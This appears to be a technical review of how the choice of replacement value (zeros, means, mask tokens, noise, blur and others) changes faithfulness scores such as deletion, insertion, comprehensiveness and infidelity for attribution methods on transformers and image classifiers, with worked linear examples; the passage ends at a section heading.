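# Perturbing Input Embeddings and Hidden States to Measure the Faithfulness of Explanations

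## Faithfulness scores and the ways to remove information

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network f by giving each feature of the input x (a pixel, a word, a column in a table of patient data) a score for its importance to that output. For an input with d features, the explanation is a list of d scores. Some methods compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each feature. LIME, a popular alternative, repeatedly hides random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Attribution methods can also score the network's internal components instead of input features.

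Explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone has to decide which explanation to believe, but people who read the explanations are poor judges of this.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this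 system because the more plausible explanations accompany the correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Similarly, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a real heat map highlights something odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation has failed or the model really does rely on something odd.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is impossible, because any explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. One widely used family of metrics removes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output changes. Knowing how a model processes a sentence helps clarify what "removing" can mean.

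### One sentence through a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can classify reviews such as "The film was surprisingly good" as positive or negative. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding of "good" is the same wherever the word appears, so the model also needs information about position. Older language models such as GPT-2 and BERT use a second vector for this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reviews this architecture, in which the sum of the two vectors is the input to the first layer. Many newer models, such as Llama, encode position inside the attention heads instead.

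From here on there is one vector at each token position, the hidden state, and every layer updates it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(0) stands for the embeddings. Attn consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position and turns the match between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to each position. This is how information about "surprisingly" can reach the position of "good". The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (these entries are the block's neurons) and projects the result back to the original size.

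An attention head in BERT can use every position in the text, while one in a GPT-style model can use only the current and earlier positions. The last position in a GPT-style model is therefore the only one with access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. After the final layer, a linear map turns a hidden state into one score per class in a classifier, or one score per vocabulary token in a model that predicts the next token.

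Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state after layer ℓ equals the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks up to that point. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, in which any component's output can influence any later component, not just the next one.

A researcher can replace a value at several points along this path. The earliest is the text itself, followed by the embedding of one token, the hidden state at one position after some layer, and the output of a single component such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron. A researcher can also replace only what one component passes to one other.

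The location of a replacement matters because information spreads between positions. Replacing the embedding of "good" affects every later computation. Replacing the hidden state at the same position after layer 6 affects only later layers, and the attention heads in the first six layers may already have copied information about the word to other positions.

### Scores with the replacement written in

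Let p(x, S) be the input x after something has happened to the features in the set S. The rule p is the perturbation function, and it says what takes the place of whatever S contained. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two scores that most later work on text uses. Write R for the features that the attribution method ranks highest, R̄ for all the others, and f(x) for the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Then

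comprehensiveness(f, x, R; p) = f(x) − f(p(x, R))

sufficiency(f, x, R; p) = f(x) − f(p(x, R̄))

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the top features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept, and lower is better. The original formulas contain no p because DeYoung and colleagues deleted the tokens from the text.

Someone must also decide how many features count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove the features one at a time in an order r and average over all N steps, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

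AOPC(f, x, r; p) = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(p(x, {r₁, …, rᵢ}))], summed over i = 1, …, N

With the highest-scoring feature first this is comprehensiveness, and with the lowest first it is sufficiency.

A toy model from the same paper shows how the scores are calculated. The model is f(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, and all four features equal 1, so the output is 1.0. Each feature contributes its coefficient, so a perfect attribution method ranks the features x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. Setting them to zero in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75. Setting the features to zero in the reverse order gives a sufficiency of 0.50.

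Changing only the replacement value can change which ranking scores higher. Suppose x₄ is almost always on in the data, with an average of 0.9, while the other features average 0.5. If each removed feature is replaced with its average, the same ranking scores 0.215, and a ranking that puts x₄ last (x₂, x₁, x₃, x₄) scores 0.26. With zeros, the ranking that puts x₄ last scores lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.75. Both results are valid because the two replacements measure different things. The feature x₄ has the largest weight, so setting it to zero changes the output a lot, but its value in this input is close to its average, so replacing it with the average changes the output little.

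Research on images mostly reports the same measurement as a pair of curves. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, plotted the probability of the predicted class as pixels disappear, most important first, and called the area under this curve the deletion score. Insertion runs the other way, starting from a fully perturbed image and restoring pixels in the same order. In the notation used above,

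deletion(f, x, r; p) = (1/N) · Σ f(p(x, {r₁, …, rᵢ}))

insertion(f, x, r; p) = (1/N) · Σ f(p(x, {rᵢ₊₁, …, rN}))

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. With equal steps, comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the deletion score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that roughly 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer detects the bird at all.

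These tests are still used on language models, but the details vary between papers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes tokens in up to 20 groups to save computation, and replaces question words with the padding token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often the predicted class changes instead of how far its probability falls, and in that paper a higher deletion score is better.

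DeYoung and colleagues' results show that one explanation can be more plausible than another but much less faithful. On a dataset of commonsense questions, they compared the attention weights of a BERT-based model with LIME. The attention weights agreed more closely with the words that human annotators had marked (0.606 against 0.544 for LIME, where 1 is perfect). But their comprehensiveness was only 0.080, barely above the 0.072 of a random ranking and well below LIME's 0.223.

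For internal components the recipe stays the same. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components S as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃))

where M is any measure of the behaviour under study and h̃ holds the values that replace the outputs of S. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. Removing the circuit tests whether the model needs it, much as comprehensiveness does for words. Replacing everything outside the circuit tests whether it is enough.

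### What can take the place of a value

The table lists common perturbation functions. Researchers who study internal components usually call the replacement "ablation", as in zero ablation and mean ablation.

| Perturbation function | What it does | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cuts the token out of the text | The token and its slot | All other words, now with new neighbours and new positions |
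| Mask token | Puts a special token (mask, padding or end of sequence) in the slot | The identity of the word | The length of the text and the position of the gap |
| Zero | Sets the vector to zeros | Everything in the vector, including what is the same for all inputs | Nothing of the vector itself; a separate position vector survives if only the token's part is zero |
| Mean | Inserts the average over a stated set of inputs | Whatever sets this input apart from the average | Whatever the inputs in the set have in common |
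| Resample | Inserts the value from another input, drawn at random | This input's own value | A realistic value, with the other input's information in it |
| Counterfactual | Inserts the value from a matched variant of the input | Only the information on which the two inputs differ | Everything they share, such as sentence structure |
| Noise | Adds random numbers to the vector | More of the information the stronger the noise | The rest of the original signal |
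| Optimised constant | Inserts the one constant that harms the output least | All variation from input to input | A fixed value that suits the rest of the model |

The counterfactual method depends on how well the paired prompts match. Li and Subramani, for example, score components with pairs in which the second prompt differs as little as possible from the first but has a different correct answer. Such pairs take work to construct and exist only for some tasks. The optimised constant, the most recent idea in the table, comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). It requires a search for the constant before the test can start.

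Published methods do not always specify a single way to remove information. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes a masking step for embeddings in its algorithm and lists zero, the mean or a special marker as example masks.

### Two demands that conflict

A good perturbation should remove the target information without producing an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the model received in training. If the output drops after an unusual replacement, the cause may be either the missing feature or the unusual input. Edin and colleagues list this confusion among the standing criticisms of perturbation tests.

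When Petsiuk and colleagues restored image regions on a plain grey canvas, an oval region could look like a balloon to the classifier, even if nothing in the original photograph suggested one. A blurred canvas reduced this effect. But blur didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. They therefore used constant values for deletion and blur for insertion, so their two scores rely on different perturbation functions. Later experiments on images have directly measured this trade-off between introducing false evidence and leaving real information behind.

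Deleting tokens from a text can shift the input away from the training distribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many implementations therefore substitute a baseline token, which keeps the length stable. Whether this keeps the input closer to the training distribution depends on the model. Mask tokens appeared throughout BERT's training, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to use its end-of-sequence token.

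A component inside the network may never output anything close to zero in normal operation. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that replacing its output with zero (zero ablation) can then send a strong and unusual signal to the next component. The paper argues that the mean is a better replacement because it is the most general estimate of what the withheld value would have been. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation.

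However, replacing a value with its mean can fail to remove information. If researchers average each position separately and only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, so the replacement removes nothing from that prompt at that position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes this problem and uses a single optimised constant for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

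Sarpong and Commey express the conflict mathematically through two definitions of a missing feature. The first keeps the remaining features fixed and draws the missing ones from a reference distribution, even if the combination makes no sense. The second averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the remaining features. This keeps the inputs plausible, but the remaining features can reveal the missing one. For example, if "New" and "City" are still in the sentence, most realistic completions restore "York". The two definitions are guaranteed to give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence never are.

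### Why raw scores do not compare across models

Even with the perturbation function fixed, a comprehensiveness of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own, because the best possible score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues compare the toy model above with a second one whose weights are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. A perfect ranking scores 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mainly on one feature and its output drops sooner. Interactions between features also affect the best possible score. It is 0.60 for a model that combines pairs of features with "or", where removing one of a pair changes nothing, and 0.925 if "and" replaces "or".

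Their remedy, normalised AOPC or NAOPC, places a score between the worst and best that any ordering of the features could achieve for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orderings, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits by extending a handful of promising orderings one feature at a time. A 512-token input to BERT took about ten minutes on a data-centre GPU.

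On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of the score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a raw score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On news articles, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Eleven studies at leading conferences compared raw scores across models, and their conclusions need to be re-examined, while comparisons of methods on a single model are more reliable.

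NAOPC does not settle which replacement to use. Edin and colleagues used special tokens throughout, including in the inputs from which they computed the limits. A different perturbation function would change the raw score and both limits, and so might change the normalised score.

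## How the replacement value reorders attribution methods

In the toy model above, every feature equalled 1, so each feature's weight was also its contribution to the output. When features take other values, a feature's weight can differ from its contribution, and the replacement value can decide which attribution method scores best. For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4. Suppose the two features average 0 and 3.5 over the dataset.

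Saliency uses the gradient as the score. The gradient here is (3, 1), so saliency ranks x₁ first. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives (3, 4) and ranks x₂ first. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 4, which agrees with gradient-times-input. But replacing x₁ with its average lowers the output by 3 · (1 − 0) = 3, and replacing x₂ with its average lowers it by only 1 · (4 − 3.5) = 0.5, so x₁ now comes first and saliency has the better ranking.

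Saliency wins with the mean only because of the numbers in this example. In any linear model, replacing feature i with the value cᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), so an ideal attribution method gives each feature that score. Integrated gradients gives these scores when its starting point is c. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the starting point to the input, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Starting from zero gives (3, 4) and starting from the averages gives (3, 0.5), so the ranking of the two features depends on the starting point the user chooses.

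### Two proofs for linear models

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generalise this to linear models with any number of features. They look for the removal order that gives the lowest (best) deletion score.

Under the first proposition, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal when features are replaced with zeros. Occlusion blanks one feature at a time and records the drop in the output. RISE hides random sets of features and averages the output over the cases where a given feature stayed visible. In a linear model, the first three methods give scores proportional to wᵢxᵢ, and RISE gives half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every feature, so all four produce the same ranking.

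The proof counts how often each feature is missing. A feature that disappears at step i stays missing until step N, so it lowers N − i + 1 of the outputs. The outputs along the deletion curve add up to

N · f(x) − Σ (N − i + 1) · w(rᵢ) · x(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the feature removed at step i. The total is lowest when the sum after the minus sign is highest. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products is highest when both lists run in the same order. The multipliers fall from N to 1, so the products wᵢxᵢ must also go from largest to smallest.

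The second proposition concerns noise. Instead of replacing a removed feature, the perturbation function adds a random number between 0 and 1 to it. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency is now optimal, together with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and so also returns the weights in a linear model. The noise has a mean of 0.5, so the expected total is

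N · f(x) + ½ · Σ (N − i + 1) · w(rᵢ)

The best order now depends only on the weights, not on the feature values, but the sign in front of the sum is now a plus. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the order that starts with the smallest weight gets the lowest deletion score. This is the reverse of saliency's ranking. The published proof minimises the sum itself for both zeros and added noise, and concludes that the largest terms come first. That conclusion is right for zeros once the missing minus sign is restored, but it is backwards for added noise. The proposition holds if the noise is subtracted instead.

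The two-feature example confirms this.

| Perturbation | Change in output from x₁ | Change in output from x₂ | Deletion score, x₁ first | Deletion score, x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | −3 | −4 | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| Replace with mean | −3 | −0.5 | **3.75** | 5.00 |
| Add noise with mean 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 8.75 | **8.25** |
| Subtract noise with mean 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | **5.25** | 5.75 |

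Noise with a mean of zero would leave the expected output of a linear model unchanged, so every ranking would tie. The error doesn't affect the main point of the two propositions, that the best ranking depends on wᵢxᵢ with one perturbation function and on wᵢ alone with another.

### Scoring the size of the drop as well

Deletion uses only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses the size of the scores. Let Φ be the list of scores and let I be the change to the input, so that the perturbed input is x − I. Then

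infidelity(Φ, f, x) = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Multiplying the scores by how far each feature moved should predict the drop in the output. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction over a distribution of perturbations the researcher chooses, so lower is better.

In a linear model, this removes the conflict between replacing with zeros and replacing with means. The weights (3, 1) correctly predict a drop of 4 when x₂ falls from 4 to 0, and a drop of 0.5 when it falls from 4 to 3.5. Their infidelity is zero for any perturbation.

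The conflict returns when the model is nonlinear. For f(x) = x² at x = 4, the gradient is 8. Replacing x with zero lowers the output by 16, or 4 per unit of change. Replacing it with 3.5 lowers the output by 3.75, or 7.5 per unit. The best score is therefore 8 for a tiny change, 7.5 for the replacement with 3.5, and 4 for the replacement with zero.

Yeh and colleagues derive the best explanation for any distribution of perturbations, as long as the first matrix below has an inverse:

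Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I Iᵀ · IG(f, x, I)]

Here IG is the average gradient on the straight line from x − I to x. Several known methods are special cases. If the perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If it sets one feature at a time to zero, multiplying the best explanation by the input gives occlusion. A particular distribution over sets of zeroed features gives Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

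Yeh and colleagues' experiments on images agree with the theory. When they removed random squares from images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the explanation optimised for random squares had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 16.03 for integrated gradients. When they switched to the perturbation that defines Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. A method's rank on this measure depends heavily on how closely its own perturbation matches the one in the test.

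A match can be useful if the perturbation reflects the question someone wants to answer. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people used explanations to try to work out which was which. They were right 88 percent of the time with the explanation optimised for removing a whole half of the image, and 47 to 53 percent of the time with three gradient-based methods. This perturbation had an advantage because the two halves were the two possible answers.

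### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tested how much rankings change in real image classifiers. Their main experiment used 14,000 explanations, 11 replacements and a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Four replacements used a single colour for the whole dataset (zero, the mean, the median and a random colour), and a fifth used the average colour of the image itself. Two used random noise, two shuffled pixels, and two scrambled the image's frequency content. The uniform noise replaced pixels instead of being added to them, so the second proposition does not apply to it. With this noise, the expected drop in a linear model would be wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which matches neither saliency nor gradient-times-input.

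The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed so much between replacements that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Insertion rankings were more stable, barely changing on the ResNet50 and changing slightly on the ViT.

But the linear proofs don't explain why insertion would be more stable than deletion, and Picard and colleagues think its stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is usually far from anything in the training data. A method can then score well by restoring whatever makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, regardless of the replacement value. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the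 deletion score came from images close to the training distribution.

Part of this difference comes from how the two scores work. Most of the area under a deletion curve builds up at the start, while the output is still high and most of the photograph is intact. The finding shows that a stable ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is faithful, because all the replacements may share the same flaw.

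### The trade-off between removing information and staying on distribution

To compare the replacements themselves, Picard and colleagues measured two properties as they gradually substituted each replacement for the original image. They measured information removal by tracking the model's logits, its class scores before conversion into probabilities, and took lower average logits to mean that less information remained. They measured how far off-distribution the image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation, which reflects how unusual the image is for the model rather than how odd it looks to a person.

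The existing replacements that removed more information also pushed the images further off-distribution. Some were not neutral, since a ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence when it received an image made up only of replacement values.

Picard and colleagues argue that generative models don't avoid the trade-off, even though they can fill a gap with realistic content. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an attribution method correctly highlights the snow, the generative model replaces it with new snow based on the surrounding context. The output barely changes, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

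They conclude that a good replacement should depend on the model but not on the image, and they construct one by optimisation. They keep the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear. The optimiser searches for phases that bring the activations just before the model's last layer as close to zero as possible. If they reach zero, only the last layer's fixed bias terms determine the output. (The optimised constants for internal components have a different target, the least harm to the output.)

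This replacement achieved a better trade-off than the others, but this is partly by design. Activations near zero leave little information in the logits, and they limit the distance to the nearest training image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test the replacement on a model whose important features are known, so it is unclear whether the resulting rankings are more faithful. Each model also needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one.

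### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to fix the score while keeping the existing replacements. They built 40 versions of the test from five replacements, four ways of dividing an image into 25 to 5,000 segments, and two ResNet50 models with different training. The replacements were the dataset's mean colour, content from a random training image, a colour from the same image, a simple fill based on the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model's reconstruction.

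One study ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs. Across 40 versions of the test, removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first when content from training images filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model filled them.

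Blücher and colleagues describe each version by R, the average probability of the original class as segments disappear in random order. A high R means the model still recognises the image well. The choice of replacement affected R most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments and 0.055 for the model. Content from other training images gave a low R even though it came from real photographs, because it did not match the rest of the picture. Mean-coloured patches badly disrupted one ResNet50 but not the other, which had learned to ignore them during training.

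R also limits how much a good ranking can gain over a random one. Deletion can improve on R by at most R, since probabilities cannot fall below zero. Removing the least important segments first can improve on it by at most 1 − R. This second test produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, so it has the same area under the curve. Adding the two gains cancels R and gives the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

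SRG = (R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

Both terms must use the same perturbation function. Across the 40 versions, SRG produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

Picard and colleagues replied that this stability depends on the choice of replacements. They tested 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements and found that SRG was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They say the results differ because the earlier study included no replacements that remove a lot of information.

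The two-feature model supports their reply. When features are replaced with zeros, SRG is 0.5 for the ranking that puts x₂ first and −0.5 for the other. When they are replaced with means, the scores are −1.25 and 1.25, respectively. SRG cancels the score of a random ranking but not the replacement's effect on individual features. In a linear model, the same ranking does better on both deletion and insertion.

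The two groups also disagree about what makes a good replacement. Blücher and colleagues consider a replacement reliable if the model stays confident in the original class after random removals, and the diffusion model did best by this standard. To Picard and colleagues, the same confidence can mean that the replacement has left the information in place. The husky example supports their view, although a sudden loss of confidence can equally come from an image that confuses the model. These two explanations cannot be distinguished using R alone.

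Some conclusions held when the replacement changed. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several replacements and found that they nearly always scored best when the test used the same one. But the advantage of a match was smaller than the difference between good and bad methods. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values based on the mean still had an SRG of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the matching version and 0.35 for the best method of a different type.

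### What benchmarks did in 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly use several replacements rather than seeking a single correct one. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements and also reports each separately. On a ViT, the deletion ranking of ten entries was the same for all three, except that two neighbours changed places. Their scores differed by 0.0003 with the mean colour. On insertion, the paper's own method without extra refinement ranked behind a competitor, MDA, when the replacement was black or mean-coloured, but ahead of it when the replacement was blurred.

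This is much more stable than the rankings of Picard and colleagues, but three replacements are an easier test than eleven, especially when none of the three is noise or a scrambled image. Schinagl and colleagues still list sensitivity to the replacement as a limitation of these metrics.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. It also tests three attribution methods on a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, with one replacement at a time. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

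| Attribution method | Zero | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM (their own) | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The order is the same in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM had an advantage because its training used the same three types of replacement.

Attribution methods with similar scores are more likely to swap ranks when the replacement changes. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the same two methods always did best on deletion, but which of them came first depended on the replacement. The paper selects attention masking, which stops a transformer from attending to the removed patches, as the most principled option. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, reports results both with the removed regions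 replaced by the clip's mean and with their tokens removed entirely.

The replacement value also matters in attribution methods that need one. Integrated gradients usually starts from a black image, so it gives no credit to black pixels even if they are important. Several recent variants use generative models to produce curved paths from noise to the image. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, kept straight paths and averaged over 16 random noise images as starting points. This version ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics, so the improvement did not require generative models.

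Repeating a test with new random draws is a weaker check than changing the function that generates the replacement values. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) repeats its deletion test with five draws of replacement values and finds that the attribution ranking beats a random order by 0.216 to 0.263. This rules out a lucky draw, but all five draws come from the same perturbation function. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows a larger danger, which is that someone can deliberately change the outcome by choosing evaluation settings that look innocent. It recommends ranking methods across many settings.

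## Five ways to remove words from a BERT input

Every pixel in an image must have some colour, but a word can be deleted from a sentence, or kept in place while the transformer stops other positions from receiving information from it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. They then trained models on incomplete inputs and measured how the faithfulness scores changed.

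### What happens to the gap

Take the sentence "The film was surprisingly good" and remove the fourth word, "surprisingly".

Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but stops every attention head from passing information from the removed word to other positions. According to the supplement to the paper, each head computes its weights as usual, multiplies the weight on the removed position by zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one. For example, if the head at "good" gives the five words weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, removing the fourth word, "surprisingly", changes the weights to 0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

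The mask token replaces the removed word. Other positions can still attend to it, so the model has a sign that a word is missing there. Zeroing the word's embedding also keeps the slot but leaves only the position vector in it, which never happens in BERT's pretraining.

Cutting the token out ("slice out") closes the gap, so "good" moves up to the fourth position.

Marginalising fills the gap with a language model's guesses. A pretrained BERT proposes completions x̃, such as "very" or "not" for the missing word, and the classifier processes each completed sentence. The final prediction is the class y with the highest weighted total:

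ŷ = argmax over y of ln Σ p(y | x̃) · p(x̃ | x, e)

Here e marks the words that stay, and p(x̃ | x, e) is the probability of the completion. The full sum takes too much computation, so Hase and colleagues drew ten completions. Drawing up to 100 did not make the predictions more robust, and even with ten the method was more than ten times slower than the others.

| Function | What the classifier processes | Length | Position of "good" |
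|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | All five words, with the fourth cut off from the rest | 5 | 5 |
| Mask token | The film was (mask token) good | 5 | 5 |
| Zero embedding | The film was (position only) good | 5 | 5 |
| Slice out | The film was good | 4 | 4 |
| Marginalise | Several sentences such as "The film was very good" | 5 | 5 |

### Accuracy when random words disappear

The experiment used two datasets. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and the model decides whether each sentence is positive or negative. For each combination of model and dataset, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

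They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. The choice of tokens did not depend on the function, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the function and treated lower accuracy as a sign that the input was further off-distribution.

Attention masking and the mask token performed best. With BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. With RoBERTa, the gap reached 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT on SST-2. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best function.

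The poor result for marginalising is surprising because its completions should look the most like real text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual an input is. A language model that fills in four out of five words in a favourable review can easily produce an ordinary unfavourable one. If the classifier then correctly labels the new text unfavourable, this counts as an error because the original label was favourable.

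The comparison was also uneven. For the other four functions, the supplement describes ten random removals per input and a majority vote over the ten predictions. Marginalising used only one removal because it was so slow. Even when each removal drops 80 percent of the tokens, a given word has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, of surviving at least one of the ten, so the vote draws on most of the sentence. The gap between zero embeddings and the mask token is better evidence, since both used the majority vote.

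For models with ordinary training, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token.

### How a random seed can affect the score

The usual objection to off-distribution inputs is that they mix the effect of missing information with the effect of unfamiliar input. This objection comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

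Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. For a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the output to change. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model. A defender of ordinary removal tests can therefore reply that the tests still show how the original model behaves, even if the inputs are unusual.

Their own objection concerns how people interpret a score. Jacovi and Goldberg had introduced the term "social misalignment" for explanations that communicate a different kind of information from the kind people expect. For example, people may assume that highlighted words were the basis of a decision when the system selected them after deciding. People expect an importance score to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence. They don't expect it to depend on the random seed or on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies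 it has apart from what it learned from the data.

Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary, one word at a time, and measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every altered input is then a single mask token, so a word's importance is f(word) − f(mask), where f is the model's output. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so training on it doesn't determine f(mask).

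Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "good" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

The reply is partly right. Both numbers are correct for inputs where a mask token replaces "good", and anyone who expects such inputs in practice needs them. But they don't measure how strongly each model treats "good" as evidence. That requires a neutral input for comparison, and training never gave either model one.

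Two copies of a model trained with different seeds can learn to rely on different words, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The argument counts only against differences that come from untrained outputs such as f(mask), which Hase and colleagues did not measure separately. Their confidence intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between test examples. On SNLI, training on incomplete inputs narrowed the interval for LIME's sufficiency from ±2.02 to ±1.68 but widened it for the best method from ±1.07 to ±1.38. It is therefore unclear how much the seed affects a typical score.

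### Training on incomplete inputs

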